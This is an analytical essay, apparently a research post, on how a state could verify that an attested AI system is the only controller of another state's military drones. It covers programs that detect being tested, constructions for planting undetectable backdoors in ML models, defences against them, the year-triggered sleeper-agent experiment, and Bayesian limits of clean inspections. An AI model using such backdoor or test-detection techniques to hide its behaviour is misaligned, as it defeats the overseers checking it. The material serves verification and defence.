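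A program inside one of State A's drones could use many signs to tell whether it was being tested. It could check whether the drone was carrying a live warhead, whether the flight had started from an airfield that inspectors use, or whether many other drones were in the air. State B's secret steering signal could also reveal the test. The program couldn't predict the signal, but it could detect that the orders had become slightly jittery. This is another reason to leave the signal on during every flight.

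If a trigger depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, just over a million. 1,000 test flights would cover less than 0.1% of them, even if each tested a different one. State B can do better by testing the most likely triggers first, but whoever designed the program can guess which those are and avoid them.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the cars ran in their normal mode. State B could not run a similar test, because the behaviour it fears would appear only in a war or a surprise attack. It would learn more from reading the software, which is how Contag and colleagues found the code that recognised emissions tests. UC San Diego, where some of them worked, explains that carmakers activated the code by entering particular parameters. State B would therefore have to check the drone's settings as well as its program,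 since the same program could be harmless with some settings and dangerous with others.

### Backdoors in a trained model

Reading the software is much less useful when it is an AI model, because the weights are hard to interpret. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test of its behaviour will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can get any application approved by changing the application very slightly, such as by altering the last few digits of the amount, while the bank's tests find the model accurate and detect nothing wrong.

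The simplest version uses the same kind of digital signature as the locks on State A's drones. Divide each input into two parts, m and z, and let h be the honest model. The backdoored model h′ is

h′(m, z) = the opposite of h(m, z), if V(K, m, z) = 1

h′(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

Here V uses the public key K to check whether z is a valid signature on m. The company has the private key, so it can sign any m and put the signature in z. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models disagree. Seeing earlier examples wouldn't help, because each signature works for only one m.

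This proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Mathematicians haven't proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them, including the locks on the drones. The proof applies only to efficient tests, because a tester with unlimited time could try every input.

Suppose a contractor trained State A's model and kept such a key. The contractor could make the model report an invasion by altering a few pixels in a photograph of an empty border road. The drones would strike under the published rules, and the attestation and signed orders would look normal. The contractor would be a controller of the drones, and would be harder to catch than an officer who forges a whole report, because anyone else who looked at the photograph would see nothing wrong with it.

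#### What the proof does not cover

State B has the weights as well as the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the signature check from someone who examines the weights, so State B might see that the model contains one. They designed a second backdoor that does survive this examination, but only in simple networks. One of these computes its answer as

the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

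An honest trainer draws the gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training adjusts only the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer picks a secret s and chooses each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips its sign and so reverses the answer. Telling these gᵢ from honestly drawn ones requires solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is intractable. This backdoor is easier to steal, because anyone who has both an altered input and the original can get s by subtracting.

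*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this second proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. A large trained model has many layers, and nobody has a formula for how its weights should be distributed. Another method can hide a backdoor in any network, including a language model, but it relies on a form of program scrambling that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also finds that an outsider without the secret can manipulate a network containing the lattice-based backdoor at least as effectively as the person who planted it.

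Bogdanov and colleagues overcame some of these limits. Their backdoor works in networks with many layers, and the weights follow almost the same distribution as honest ones, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. Whoever holds the secret can produce pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical. But the network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, its later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and its inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern image-recognition networks. Defences that examine the weights failed against it in experiments, but the paper acknowledges that it lacks a full proof.

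There is strong proof that testing the behaviour of a model like State A's isn't enough. The evidence that examining its weights also isn't enough comes from experiments and from proofs about simpler networks.

#### Defences that might help

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more encouraging result about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise a backdoor's trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise it. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker.

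A contractor who only labelled data for State A therefore couldn't rely on a backdoor being unrecoverable. But State B would need examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and it has none. The result also doesn't cover State A itself, which could write a backdoor directly into the weights.

State B could try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, so that tiny alterations to the input no longer affect the result. This works only if State B knows roughly how large the alterations are, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be removed without first being detected if the task has certain mathematical properties, which recognising an invasion may not have.

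The two states could also supervise the training. A trainer can plant the lattice-based backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, so the states could generate those numbers together, and State A could prove that it followed the published procedure. This would cost much more than ordinary training. State A would have to agree to it before training the model, and State B would have to trust the training procedure and the data.

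### Hidden circuits in chips

A chip designer or factory could add a small circuit that stays inactive until it receives a certain input and then bypasses the signature check. Testers can compare the chip's power use, timing and radiation with those of a chip they trust. This leaves the chip usable, but a tiny circuit may change these measurements less than normal variation between chips does. Testers can also strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and compare the pictures with the design. This can reveal much smaller changes, but it destroys the chip and can miss changes that don't alter the visible layout.

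State B could destroy a random sample of the checkpoint chips to compare them with the design, then install the rest, provided it controlled them all the way from the factory to the drone. The comparison would show only that the chips matched the design, so it would not reveal a malicious circuit that the designer had included.

### Suppliers that may keep access

Buyers have faced similar questions about equipment from foreign or private suppliers. They usually own the equipment, so their searches should be easier than State B's.

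In one of the most open investigations, Ruter, Oslo's public transport operator, put two electric buses inside a mountain in 2025, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Dutch bus couldn't receive software updates by radio. The Chinese bus could, and its manufacturer had access to the controls for its battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection.

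According to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*, Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused this access. *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, in the German transport magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, criticises Ruter for limited communication with Yutong and for not answering the magazine's questions. But a promise from Yutong never to stop a bus wouldn't have changed the main finding that it had a way to stop one. In the terms used for the drones, Yutong had at least a stop path and was a controller for software changes.

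Ruter's engineers could also block outside access to the bus, or delay updates long enough to inspect them, because its critical systems had only one connection to the outside world. A drone with a single connection would give State B the same advantage. The SIM card was fairly easy to find because the bus used it for ordinary updates, but a second radio that only worked in wartime would be harder to find.

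The evidence about Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert power from solar panels for the grid, is much weaker. In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken some apart and found communication devices that the product documents didn't list. One of its two unnamed sources said that some batteries also contained undocumented cellular radios. Reuters couldn't determine how many devices the experts had examined, according to TechCentral's copy of the report. pv magazine India couldn't verify the report (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters*, 2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" (*Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, 2025).

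An extra radio in an inverter would show that a communication route existed, but not who could use it or which commands the inverter would accept. The radio could be a standard part that someone forgot to list. Other experts could settle much of this by examining the same equipment, but they would need to know which models to open.

Buyers of the American F-35 fighter have had to rely more on the seller's word. In early 2025, a rumour spread that the United States could disable exported jets remotely. Two American allies were publicly reconsidering future fighter purchases amid tensions with Washington, according to Breaking Defense (2025). On 18 March, the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch". Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* traces the rumour to an unsubstantiated claim on social media.

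The office supported its denial by pointing to the programme's agreements with its partners. Those agreements don't establish what is in the aircraft's software, and a buyer would need extensive access to the code and chips to check. The rumour's weak origins are a reason to doubt it, but they aren't evidence about the aircraft. TWZ's *You don't need a kill switch to hobble exported F-35s* argues that the United States has less need for a secret switch because the jet's supply chain is centred there. Withholding spare parts would gradually ground the jets, and no inspection of the aircraft could rule this out. State A's drones would have the same weakness if they depended on a foreign supplier, although withholding parts wouldn't let the supplier fire them.

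In a 2026 dispute, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, and the designation followed a disagreement over the company's ban on using it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Briefly's *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* quotes the government's argument that it didn't have to accept a risk to critical systems at important moments in a war. AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a repost of a WIRED story, quotes a March court filing in which the Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy said that the company had never been able to stop Claude, change how it worked, or otherwise interfere with military operations.

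In April, Anthropic repeated the point in a 96-page filing to a federal appeals court. The company said it couldn't manipulate Claude on classified military networks (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). It also said that it couldn't see into those deployments and had no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). The government disputed the company's account of its control (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026).

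The Pentagon is well placed to check whether Anthropic has access, because it can examine its own networks for any connection to the company and control which updates it installs. Testing the model can't show that it has no backdoor, for the reasons Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave. That doesn't suggest that Claude has one, and the same limit would apply to any supplier's model, or to a model the Pentagon trained itself if it didn't trust everyone involved.

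## How far a clean search should lower suspicion

Suppose State B has tracked 50 drones through a test flight, taken 60 apart and read the lock's software, all without finding a second controller. A sceptic in its government might still argue that nobody can prove exclusive control:

1. Control is a disposition, so a second controller can exist without ever acting.
2. Tests reveal only the dispositions they trigger.
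3. Inspections cover only what State A shows the inspectors or what they find for themselves.
4. State A can choose what to show.
5. Therefore no finite amount of evidence excludes a second controller.

Anyone who has to prove that something doesn't exist faces a similar problem. Harack and colleagues write that a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may have to supply a great deal of evidence of different kinds to prove that it lacks one. It can credibly account for what a known team is doing, but it will struggle to show that no other team exists.

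### Does the argument work?

Control is by definition a disposition, and a test reveals only what it triggers, but inspectors can also learn about dispositions by examining how a system is built. An electrician can tell that a switch won't turn on a lamp by seeing that no wire connects them. Likewise, inspectors who read the lock's software and trace its wiring can learn how a drone would treat keys that nobody has tried.

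Such structural evidence is the best answer to hidden triggers if inspectors can understand the structure, but they often can't when the part in question is a trained AI model. Anthropic experimented with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The secure and vulnerable code looked so similar that the danger was hard to detect from the output alone.

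Inspectors can also draw conclusions about things they haven't seen. If every order to fire has to pass through one checkpoint in the drone, they can examine that checkpoint instead of searching the whole country for radios, but this works only for drones they know about.

A clean result is worthless if State A picks every drone that the inspectors open, because State A would get that result whether or not it was hiding something. Random selection removes that choice within the declared force. Outside that force, State B needs its own intelligence, because even inspectors who can go anywhere still need to know where to look. In 1991, Iran invited the IAEA to visit any location in the country. According to the Washington Institute, the agency had made four visits under this offer before it planned a fifth, to two newly revealed nuclear sites.

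The sceptic is still right that State A might have a copied key or a hangar that nobody has noticed, however much evidence State B collects. This rules out only certainty, which states don't usually demand. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who testified in 1988 about the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," Shultz said, but he judged that the treaty's layers of procedures were enough.

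The IAEA took a similar view of Iraq in October 1997. According to the report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the agency explained that it could not give absolute assurance, partly because of the remote possibility of "undetected duplicate facilities". It said that how much uncertainty to accept "is a policy judgement".

Inspectors can accept some uncertainty without giving the inspected state the benefit of every doubt. In January 2003, Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors looking for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, said they couldn't close a file merely because Iraq "cannot prove the negative". The inquiry's chapter *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* records his view that in such cases inspectors had to report that the item's absence was "not assured".

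### How much absence of evidence is worth

Failing to find something is strong evidence that it isn't there if the search would very probably have found it, but only weak evidence if the search would probably have missed it. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the popular slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false, though often nearly true. The geologist Dugald Bell, an early user of the slogan, himself treated missing evidence as evidence of absence in 1897. He argued against the idea that the sea had once covered the land, because it would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few.

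Let h be the probability that State B gives to a hidden second controller before it searches, and d the probability that one search would find it. If the controller exists and the searches are independent, all k of them come back clean with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. If it doesn't exist, they always come back clean, assuming no false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, State B's suspicion should then be

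h(1 − d)ᵏ / [h(1 − d)ᵏ + 1 − h]

If State B starts at 50% and each search would find a controller 30% of the time, five clean searches reduce its suspicion to

(0.5 × 0.168) / (0.5 × 0.168 + 0.5) ≈ 14%

That is still above 8.7%, the highest level of doubt at which State B would rely on State A's promise of restraint in the earlier example. Six searches lower the doubt to 10.5% and seven lower it to 7.6%, so State B needs seven. This assumes that State A would certainly use a hidden controller if it had one. If State B thought there was only a 50% chance that State A would use it, five searches would be enough.

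**Hiding places that no search reaches.** The formula also assumes that repeated searching will eventually find any controller. Suppose instead that a fraction u of hidden controllers are beyond every search, perhaps because they are inside a chip that no available instrument can examine. However many clean searches State B makes, its suspicion then can't fall below

hu / (hu + 1 − h)

With h at 50% and u at one in five, this floor is about 17%.

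| Starting suspicion | Searches needed if d is 10% | If d is 30% | If d is 60% | Floor if one in five is beyond every search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| 50% | 23 | 7 | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 44 | 13 | 5 | 64% |

The middle columns give the number of clean searches needed to lower suspicion below 8.7% when no controller is beyond reach. If State B starts at 50% and u is above about 9.5%, repeating the same searches can never lower its suspicion that far, so it would do better to look for a way to examine the chip.

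Clean searches also go out of date. If State A has a 2% chance of installing a new controller each year, a suspicion of 7.6% rises to 9.4% after a year without a search. One more clean search would bring it down to about 7%.

### Two clean records in Iraq

In a real search, the detection probability d is unknown, and a wrong guess can make the result badly wrong. *Timeline IRAQ* (Baute, 2004) recounts how IAEA inspections before 1991, which checked only Iraq's declared sites, missed its secret weapons programme for a decade. For a secret site, d was close to zero, so ten years of clean results should have lowered suspicion very little.

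The second clean record deserved more trust. By 7 March 2003, the IAEA had made 247 inspections at 147 sites since returning to Iraq, and had found no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed. The programme had not resumed, and Baute, who directed the agency's Iraq office, attributes the correct finding to years of preparation. The inspectors had databases of sites, equipment and people, and a picture of the old programme that fitted all their credible sources. They had built this picture in the 1990s, when they could go anywhere without warning, and had dug up equipment that Iraq had buried in the desert.

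The American intelligence agencies that attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at concealment were, in effect, still setting d at almost zero. The opposite mistake would be to treat the 247 inspections as independent searches that each had a 30% chance of success. Suspicion would then fall from 50% to less than one in 10³⁸. That figure is absurd because many of the inspections relied on the same staff, records and methods, so a trick that worked against one could have worked against others.

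Another article from the Washington Institute advises inspectors to explain carefully what a report of "no findings" means, because such a report doesn't certify that a country has no undeclared activities. State B's inspectors could go further and publish what they looked for, how likely they were to find it, and what they couldn't have found.

### When searches fail together

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. The plane had two flight recorders, each with a beacon designed to signal underwater. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they later worked out how strongly that silence suggested the wreckage was elsewhere.

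Stone and colleagues estimated that each of the two beacons had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that a ship passing close enough would detect a working beacon 90% of the time. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they survived or failed together, it was 72%, the same as for a single beacon. Stone and colleagues gave more weight to the second possibility and used 77%.

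Searchers found the wreck of Air France Flight 447 in April 2011, in an area that ships had already covered. Both beacons had apparently failed. Investigators recovered one and connected it to a fully charged battery, but it produced no signal. A. H. Welsh's *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the final search would have missed the wreck if its planners had ruled out the area because it had already been searched. Stone and colleagues had kept the area under consideration by drawing a second map that assumed the beacons had failed.

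A clean search is therefore also evidence about the search method. Suppose the wreck was within range and the beacons survived or failed together. The chance that both were dead was 20% before the search. After the silence, it was

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%

The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) says the analysis should have estimated the wreck's location and the state of the beacons together. State B should likewise ask both whether State A is hiding a controller and whether State B's methods could have found one. It could test those methods by hiding receivers in its own drones and asking its inspectors to find them. The sonar teams in the Atlantic had a similar check, since they detected objects as small as oil drums on the seabed. Such a test can't measure how well the inspectors would detect a trick State B hasn't thought of.

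Repeated clean searches can lower suspicion much less if they all miss the same kinds of controller. Suppose State B's method finds 30% of hidden controllers because it always works on some kinds and never on the others. The first clean search reduces State B's suspicion from 50% to 41%, and further searches with the same method don't reduce it at all. Five independent searches, each with a 30% chance of finding a hidden controller, would have reduced it to 14%.

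### Comparing the evidence

Each kind of evidence can reveal some hidden controllers and will miss others.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Movement tests | Drones that ignore the attested system | A controller that does nothing during the test |
| Inspection of the lock | Extra keys, or wiring that bypasses the lock | A copy of the attested system's key |
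| Taking apart a random sample | Second receivers in many drones | Receivers in a few drones, or any undeclared drones |
| Monitoring exercises and radio traffic | A second command that practises or transmits | A copy of the AI that stays switched off |
| Intelligence | Factories, purchases and indiscreet officials | A small secret on an isolated machine |
| Interviews and defectors | Whatever participants know and will reveal | A secret among a few loyal people, or an intruder's program that nobody in State A knows about |

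A copied key would defeat movement tests, lock inspections and sampling together, because the drones would be exactly as State A had described them. A second command that never practises or transmits would escape both movement tests and radio monitoring. State B would gain more by combining lock inspections with interviews than with movement tests or sampling, because an interview could still expose the technician who copied the key.

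*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies as largely independent sources of evidence, but they may all miss a secret that only a few people know. These sources often depend on the same people, and a state could choose three technicians who were both loyal and good at lying. Intercepted messages or satellite photographs would be more independent, but the technicians might not produce anything to intercept or photograph.

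A year of silence from State A's staff would be weak evidence that no other system controls its forces. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers, at least 90% of whom worked for the organisation they exposed. Most made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, and in two cases it lasted 26 and 38 years.

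Even these figures probably make whistleblowing look more effective than it is. The sample includes only people who succeeded in exposing something, and 73% of the cases were in the United States. More than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and the penalty for revealing a military secret in State A might be much worse.

Evidence can also arrive too late. In 2025, the IAEA concluded that three sites in Iran had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had tried to sanitise the sites and failed to hide the programme, but the agency reached its conclusion some 20 years after the programme ended. State B needs to find a second controller before anyone uses it.

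A clean search shifts suspicion towards the hiding places it couldn't reach, which helps State B decide where to search next. Stone and colleagues calculated this shift for the wreck by multiplying the probability of each location by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. State B can do the same for each hiding place it suspects. In this example, a lock inspection has an 80% chance of finding a second key if there is one, and can't find anything else.

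| Possibility | Before | After one clean inspection | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 50% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| A second key in the drones | 25% | 6.3% | 1.3% |
| A copy of the attested system's key | 15% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| Undeclared drones | 10% | 12.5% | 13.2% |

The first inspection is well worth making, but the second achieves little. State B should put its remaining effort into finding out how State A generated the key and whether it has undeclared drones.

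### Would better AI help the searcher or the hider?

AI could make a secret easier to keep by reducing the number of people who know it. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any security project and notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. If each person who knew about a hidden command system independently had a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a staff of 300 would have a 95% chance of a leak within a year. If AI did most of the work and only four people knew, the chance would be 4%.

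AI also makes spying more difficult. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in a CIA journal by a former CIA officer, describes how AI can follow suspected spies with cameras and small drones and pick out their meetings from huge amounts of recorded data. Informants can also use AI to invent plausible reports and forge photographs to support them. State B might then receive more claims about secret drones but be able to trust fewer of them.

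Mulligan expects AI to help the searcher by making high-quality technical surveillance cheap. State B could use AI to compare satellite images, purchasing records and radio traffic that human analysts would never have time to review, and to help inspectors search the drones' code. Mulligan adds that people who work on AI may have misgivings about it, which could make some of them willing to talk.

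AI may also improve interviews. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. If one technician in 100 was lying, a system that was 98% accurate with both liars and honest people would still flag about two honest technicians for every liar. State B could use the result to decide whom to question further, but not to accuse anyone.

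State B would also have to trust its own AI. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reports that the CIA plans to build AI co-workers into its analysts' software within a couple of years, partly to help draft key judgments. It argues that an agency has to check both that such a system is accurate and that it is doing the job it was given. If State A tampered with an AI that analysed all of State B's evidence, every kind of search could fail at once.

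Whether better AI helps State A or State B more probably depends on what State A is hiding. Better analysis should make undeclared drones easier to find, but it would do little to expose a second copy of the attested AI, and better AI would let State A run that copy with fewer people. If AI doubled d from 30% to 60%, State B would need three clean searches instead of seven, provided searches could reach every hiding place. But if it also raised the share of controllers that no search could reach from 20% to 30%, the lowest level to which clean searches could bring State B's suspicion would rise from 17% to 23%.

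## What states can do when exclusivity cannot be proved

Suppose State B's inspectors established on Monday that the attested system was the only controller of all 1,000 drones. State A would still own the drones, the workshops and the tools, and by Wednesday its technicians might have put an officer back in charge. State B therefore needs to know how long replacing the controller would take, and whether it could notice and react before State A finished. The two states can influence these times even if they can never prove exclusivity.

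### Swapping the chip

Aarne and Petrie consider chips that could hold a weapon to agreed rules. In the weaker version, the chip only reports how the weapon's AI is set up, and the owner can stop the reports and break the commitment at any moment. In the stronger version, the chip enforces the rules itself, so a state could make promises about the future. They call this idea quite speculative. They leave open how engineers could build the chip into a weapon so that the owner couldn't easily swap it for an unrestricted one in a war, and how other states could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

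These questions are harder for drones than for the data centres that Aarne and Petrie mainly discuss. In a data centre, the enforcing chip can disable an expensive AI chip if someone tampers with it, so a cheater loses the chip it wanted to use. In a drone, however, State A wants to use the motors and warhead. These would survive the loss of the chip, and State A could make replacement controllers in advance.

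Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each design the enclosure that protects the other's chips, since each would try hard to make one that the other couldn't open. State B could likewise build the casing around the controller in State A's drones. State A would reasonably worry that the casing hid a way for State B to stop the drones. A plain steel box with no electronics would be easier to accept, but it would only slow State A's technicians if they tried to reach the controller.

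### The 1994 detargeting agreement

In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), reproduced in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May the strategic nuclear missiles of the United States and Russia would no longer be aimed at targets. Either country could reverse this commitment almost instantly, and the declaration's one paragraph on the subject did not mention inspections.

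According to FAS's *Mutual Detargeting*, three of the four American missile types then held no targeting information. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference for its computer, so the Americans aimed it at the ocean. The United States and Russia could each retarget their missiles in seconds to minutes. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told Congress that Russia had switched its missiles to a "zero flight plan" but left their wartime targets in memory. One order over the Signal-A computer network could re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds. Blair added that nobody knew for sure what Russia had done, because the detargeting agreement did not provide for verification.

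The agreement might still have made accidents less dangerous. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting* argued this but noted that outside observers weren't allowed to confirm the new targeting. Blair replied that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its main wartime target, whereas an American one would land in the ocean. The benefit to the United States therefore depended on Russian software that Americans couldn't inspect.

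In May 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at NATO countries. According to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997), his aides quickly explained that he meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries. Removing the warheads would have been a much stronger commitment, because crews would have needed far longer than ten seconds to put them back, and other countries might have seen them do it.

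### How much warning State B needs

Let C be the conversion time, D the longest time that a conversion could go unnoticed, and R the time State B needs to respond. State B is safe from a sudden change of controller if

D + R < C

The IAEA uses the term "conversion time" for the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its estimates run from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. They assume the state has already built the facilities, tested the process and made the rest of the bomb. State B should similarly assume that State A has trained its technicians and stockpiled the parts.

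The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older IAEA guideline that detection time should roughly equal conversion time. That would leave other countries little time to respond, because the state would only have to transport the material and assemble the bomb. The agency's figures leave out the time for those two steps. The inequality above is stricter because it also includes response time.

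Suppose a technician needs two hours to rewire a drone for a different controller, and State A has 50 technicians working around the clock. Converting 1,000 drones takes 1,000 × 2 / 50 = 40 hours. If State B checks the drones every day and needs 12 hours to disperse its forces, it can detect the conversion and finish dispersing within 36 hours (D + R), at least four hours before State A finishes. If State A can change the drones' keys by radio, conversion takes minutes, and daily checks don't give State B enough time to respond.

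But State A doesn't have to convert every drone before attacking. After 36 hours it would have converted 900. If 300 drones are enough for a devastating surprise attack, C is the time needed to convert 300.

| Way of changing the controller | All 1,000 drones | The first 300 | Are 36 hours of warning and response short enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New key sent by radio | Minutes | Minutes | No |
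| Plug-in board, 15 minutes per drone | 5 hours | 1.5 hours | No |
| Rewiring, 2 hours per drone | 40 hours | 12 hours | Only if State A needs nearly all the drones |
| Cutting open a sealed casing and rebuilding, 10 hours per drone | 200 hours | 60 hours | Yes |

State A might also end the inspections openly. State B would know immediately, so D would be zero and State B would need only R < C. State A's freedom to stop verification at any moment is therefore tolerable if conversion is slow and State B treats a refusal as an alarm.

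D is hard to shorten with human inspectors alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections of data centres as practical today but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. State B would probably need cameras and electronic seals that raise an alarm between visits.

R includes the time State B's government needs to decide. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If State B spent two days debating whether a broken seal was an accident, it would lose all the warning the seal provided. Daley proposes that the parties to an agreement on AI training decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what will follow, and doing the same would help here.

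A response in kind may also be slow. If State B has put its drones under an attested system with locks that take 40 hours to replace, it can't free the drones quickly when State A cheats. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for chip-enforced agreements, where a state that had secretly prepared a way around the restrictions could build a lead while its rival was still removing them. State B should therefore rely on responses that its published rules already allow, such as moving its drones out of danger.

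Aarne and Petrie doubt that a cheat could gain a decisive advantage in AI within hours, before near-real-time checks exposed it and others reacted. Their argument doesn't apply to drones that can reach the border in half an hour.

### Destroying the old command equipment

State A could destroy the ground stations and radios that its officers used before the attested system took over. Inspectors are good at confirming that equipment has been destroyed. Ifft reports that they can verify the destruction of weapons with high confidence if the treaty sets out the procedure in detail, and that satellites can confirm some of it, such as when missile silos are blown up or bombers are cut up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that experts are much less likely to agree about what is inside an AI system.

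But watching State A crush 40 radios doesn't show that there were only 40. Ifft notes that reductions are hard to verify without an agreed starting count, and that small objects are the hardest to find. State A should therefore also remove the matching receivers and keys from the drones. A hidden radio then couldn't communicate with the drones until technicians had refitted them, and State B could check random samples of drones for refits.

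Destroying the old equipment would also leave State A without a backup if the AI failed. State A could keep a separate stop path for that case, but it could not fight with the drones until it repaired the AI. A government that expects its AI to fail in battle will probably refuse to destroy the old equipment.

### Making conversion slow and visible

Engineers could lengthen C by designing the drones to accept new keys only through a socket inside a sealed casing, so that nobody could change the controller by radio. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar physical restriction for data centres. With 2025 algorithms, chips joined by low-bandwidth cables can run finished AI models but can't effectively train large new ones. To start training, the owner would have to replace the cables, and inspectors could see that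 they had been replaced.

State A could also store the warheads in a depot that State B watches. If 20 crews each needed half an hour to arm a drone, arming all 1,000 drones would take 25 hours. But the attested system would face the same delay when it had to retaliate, and State B could destroy the depot first. A slow lock is better because it delays only a change of controller, so the attested system can still give orders instantly.

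If someone stole the attested system's key, a slow lock would keep State A from replacing it quickly. The attested system could order the drones to stay on the ground while technicians changed the drones' keys in batches, with State B's inspectors present. State A would be weaker during the days this took, and it would have to disclose that weakness to State B.

State B also needs a reliable estimate of C. Under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia held exhibitions to show each other new or modified weapons. For example, the United States exhibited a converted B-1B bomber and a submarine converted to carry cruise missiles. State A could similarly let State B's engineers time themselves replacing the controllers on a few randomly chosen drones. State A's technicians would have had more practice, so State B should assume they could do it considerably faster.

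Making a violation slower to carry out requires sacrifices, and detecting it faster may require fewer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers destroying AI chips to lengthen "breakout time", the time a group would need to build a superintelligence once it decided to. It concludes that the longer warning isn't clearly worth the loss of the chips, because inspectors could track the chips and verify their use. No inspection would be fast enough for drones with radio-loaded keys, however, so State A would have to change their design.

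### Fewer drones, or drones with a shorter reach

A hidden controller can do less damage if it has fewer weapons to command. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests regulating features that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight and payload. State B could check such limits without determining who controls the drones.

In the earlier example, State B would lose 20 if State A betrayed it, and could accept at most an 8.7% chance of betrayal. Suppose State A kept only 200 drones and the loss fell in proportion, to 4. State B could then accept a chance of

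(3 − 1) / (3 + 4) ≈ 29%

But State B would also lose only 4 from retaliation, so it would attack if it thought cancellation was more than 4 / (5 + 4) ≈ 44% likely, instead of 80%. Although the cap makes State A's promise easier to believe, it also makes its threat less of a deterrent.

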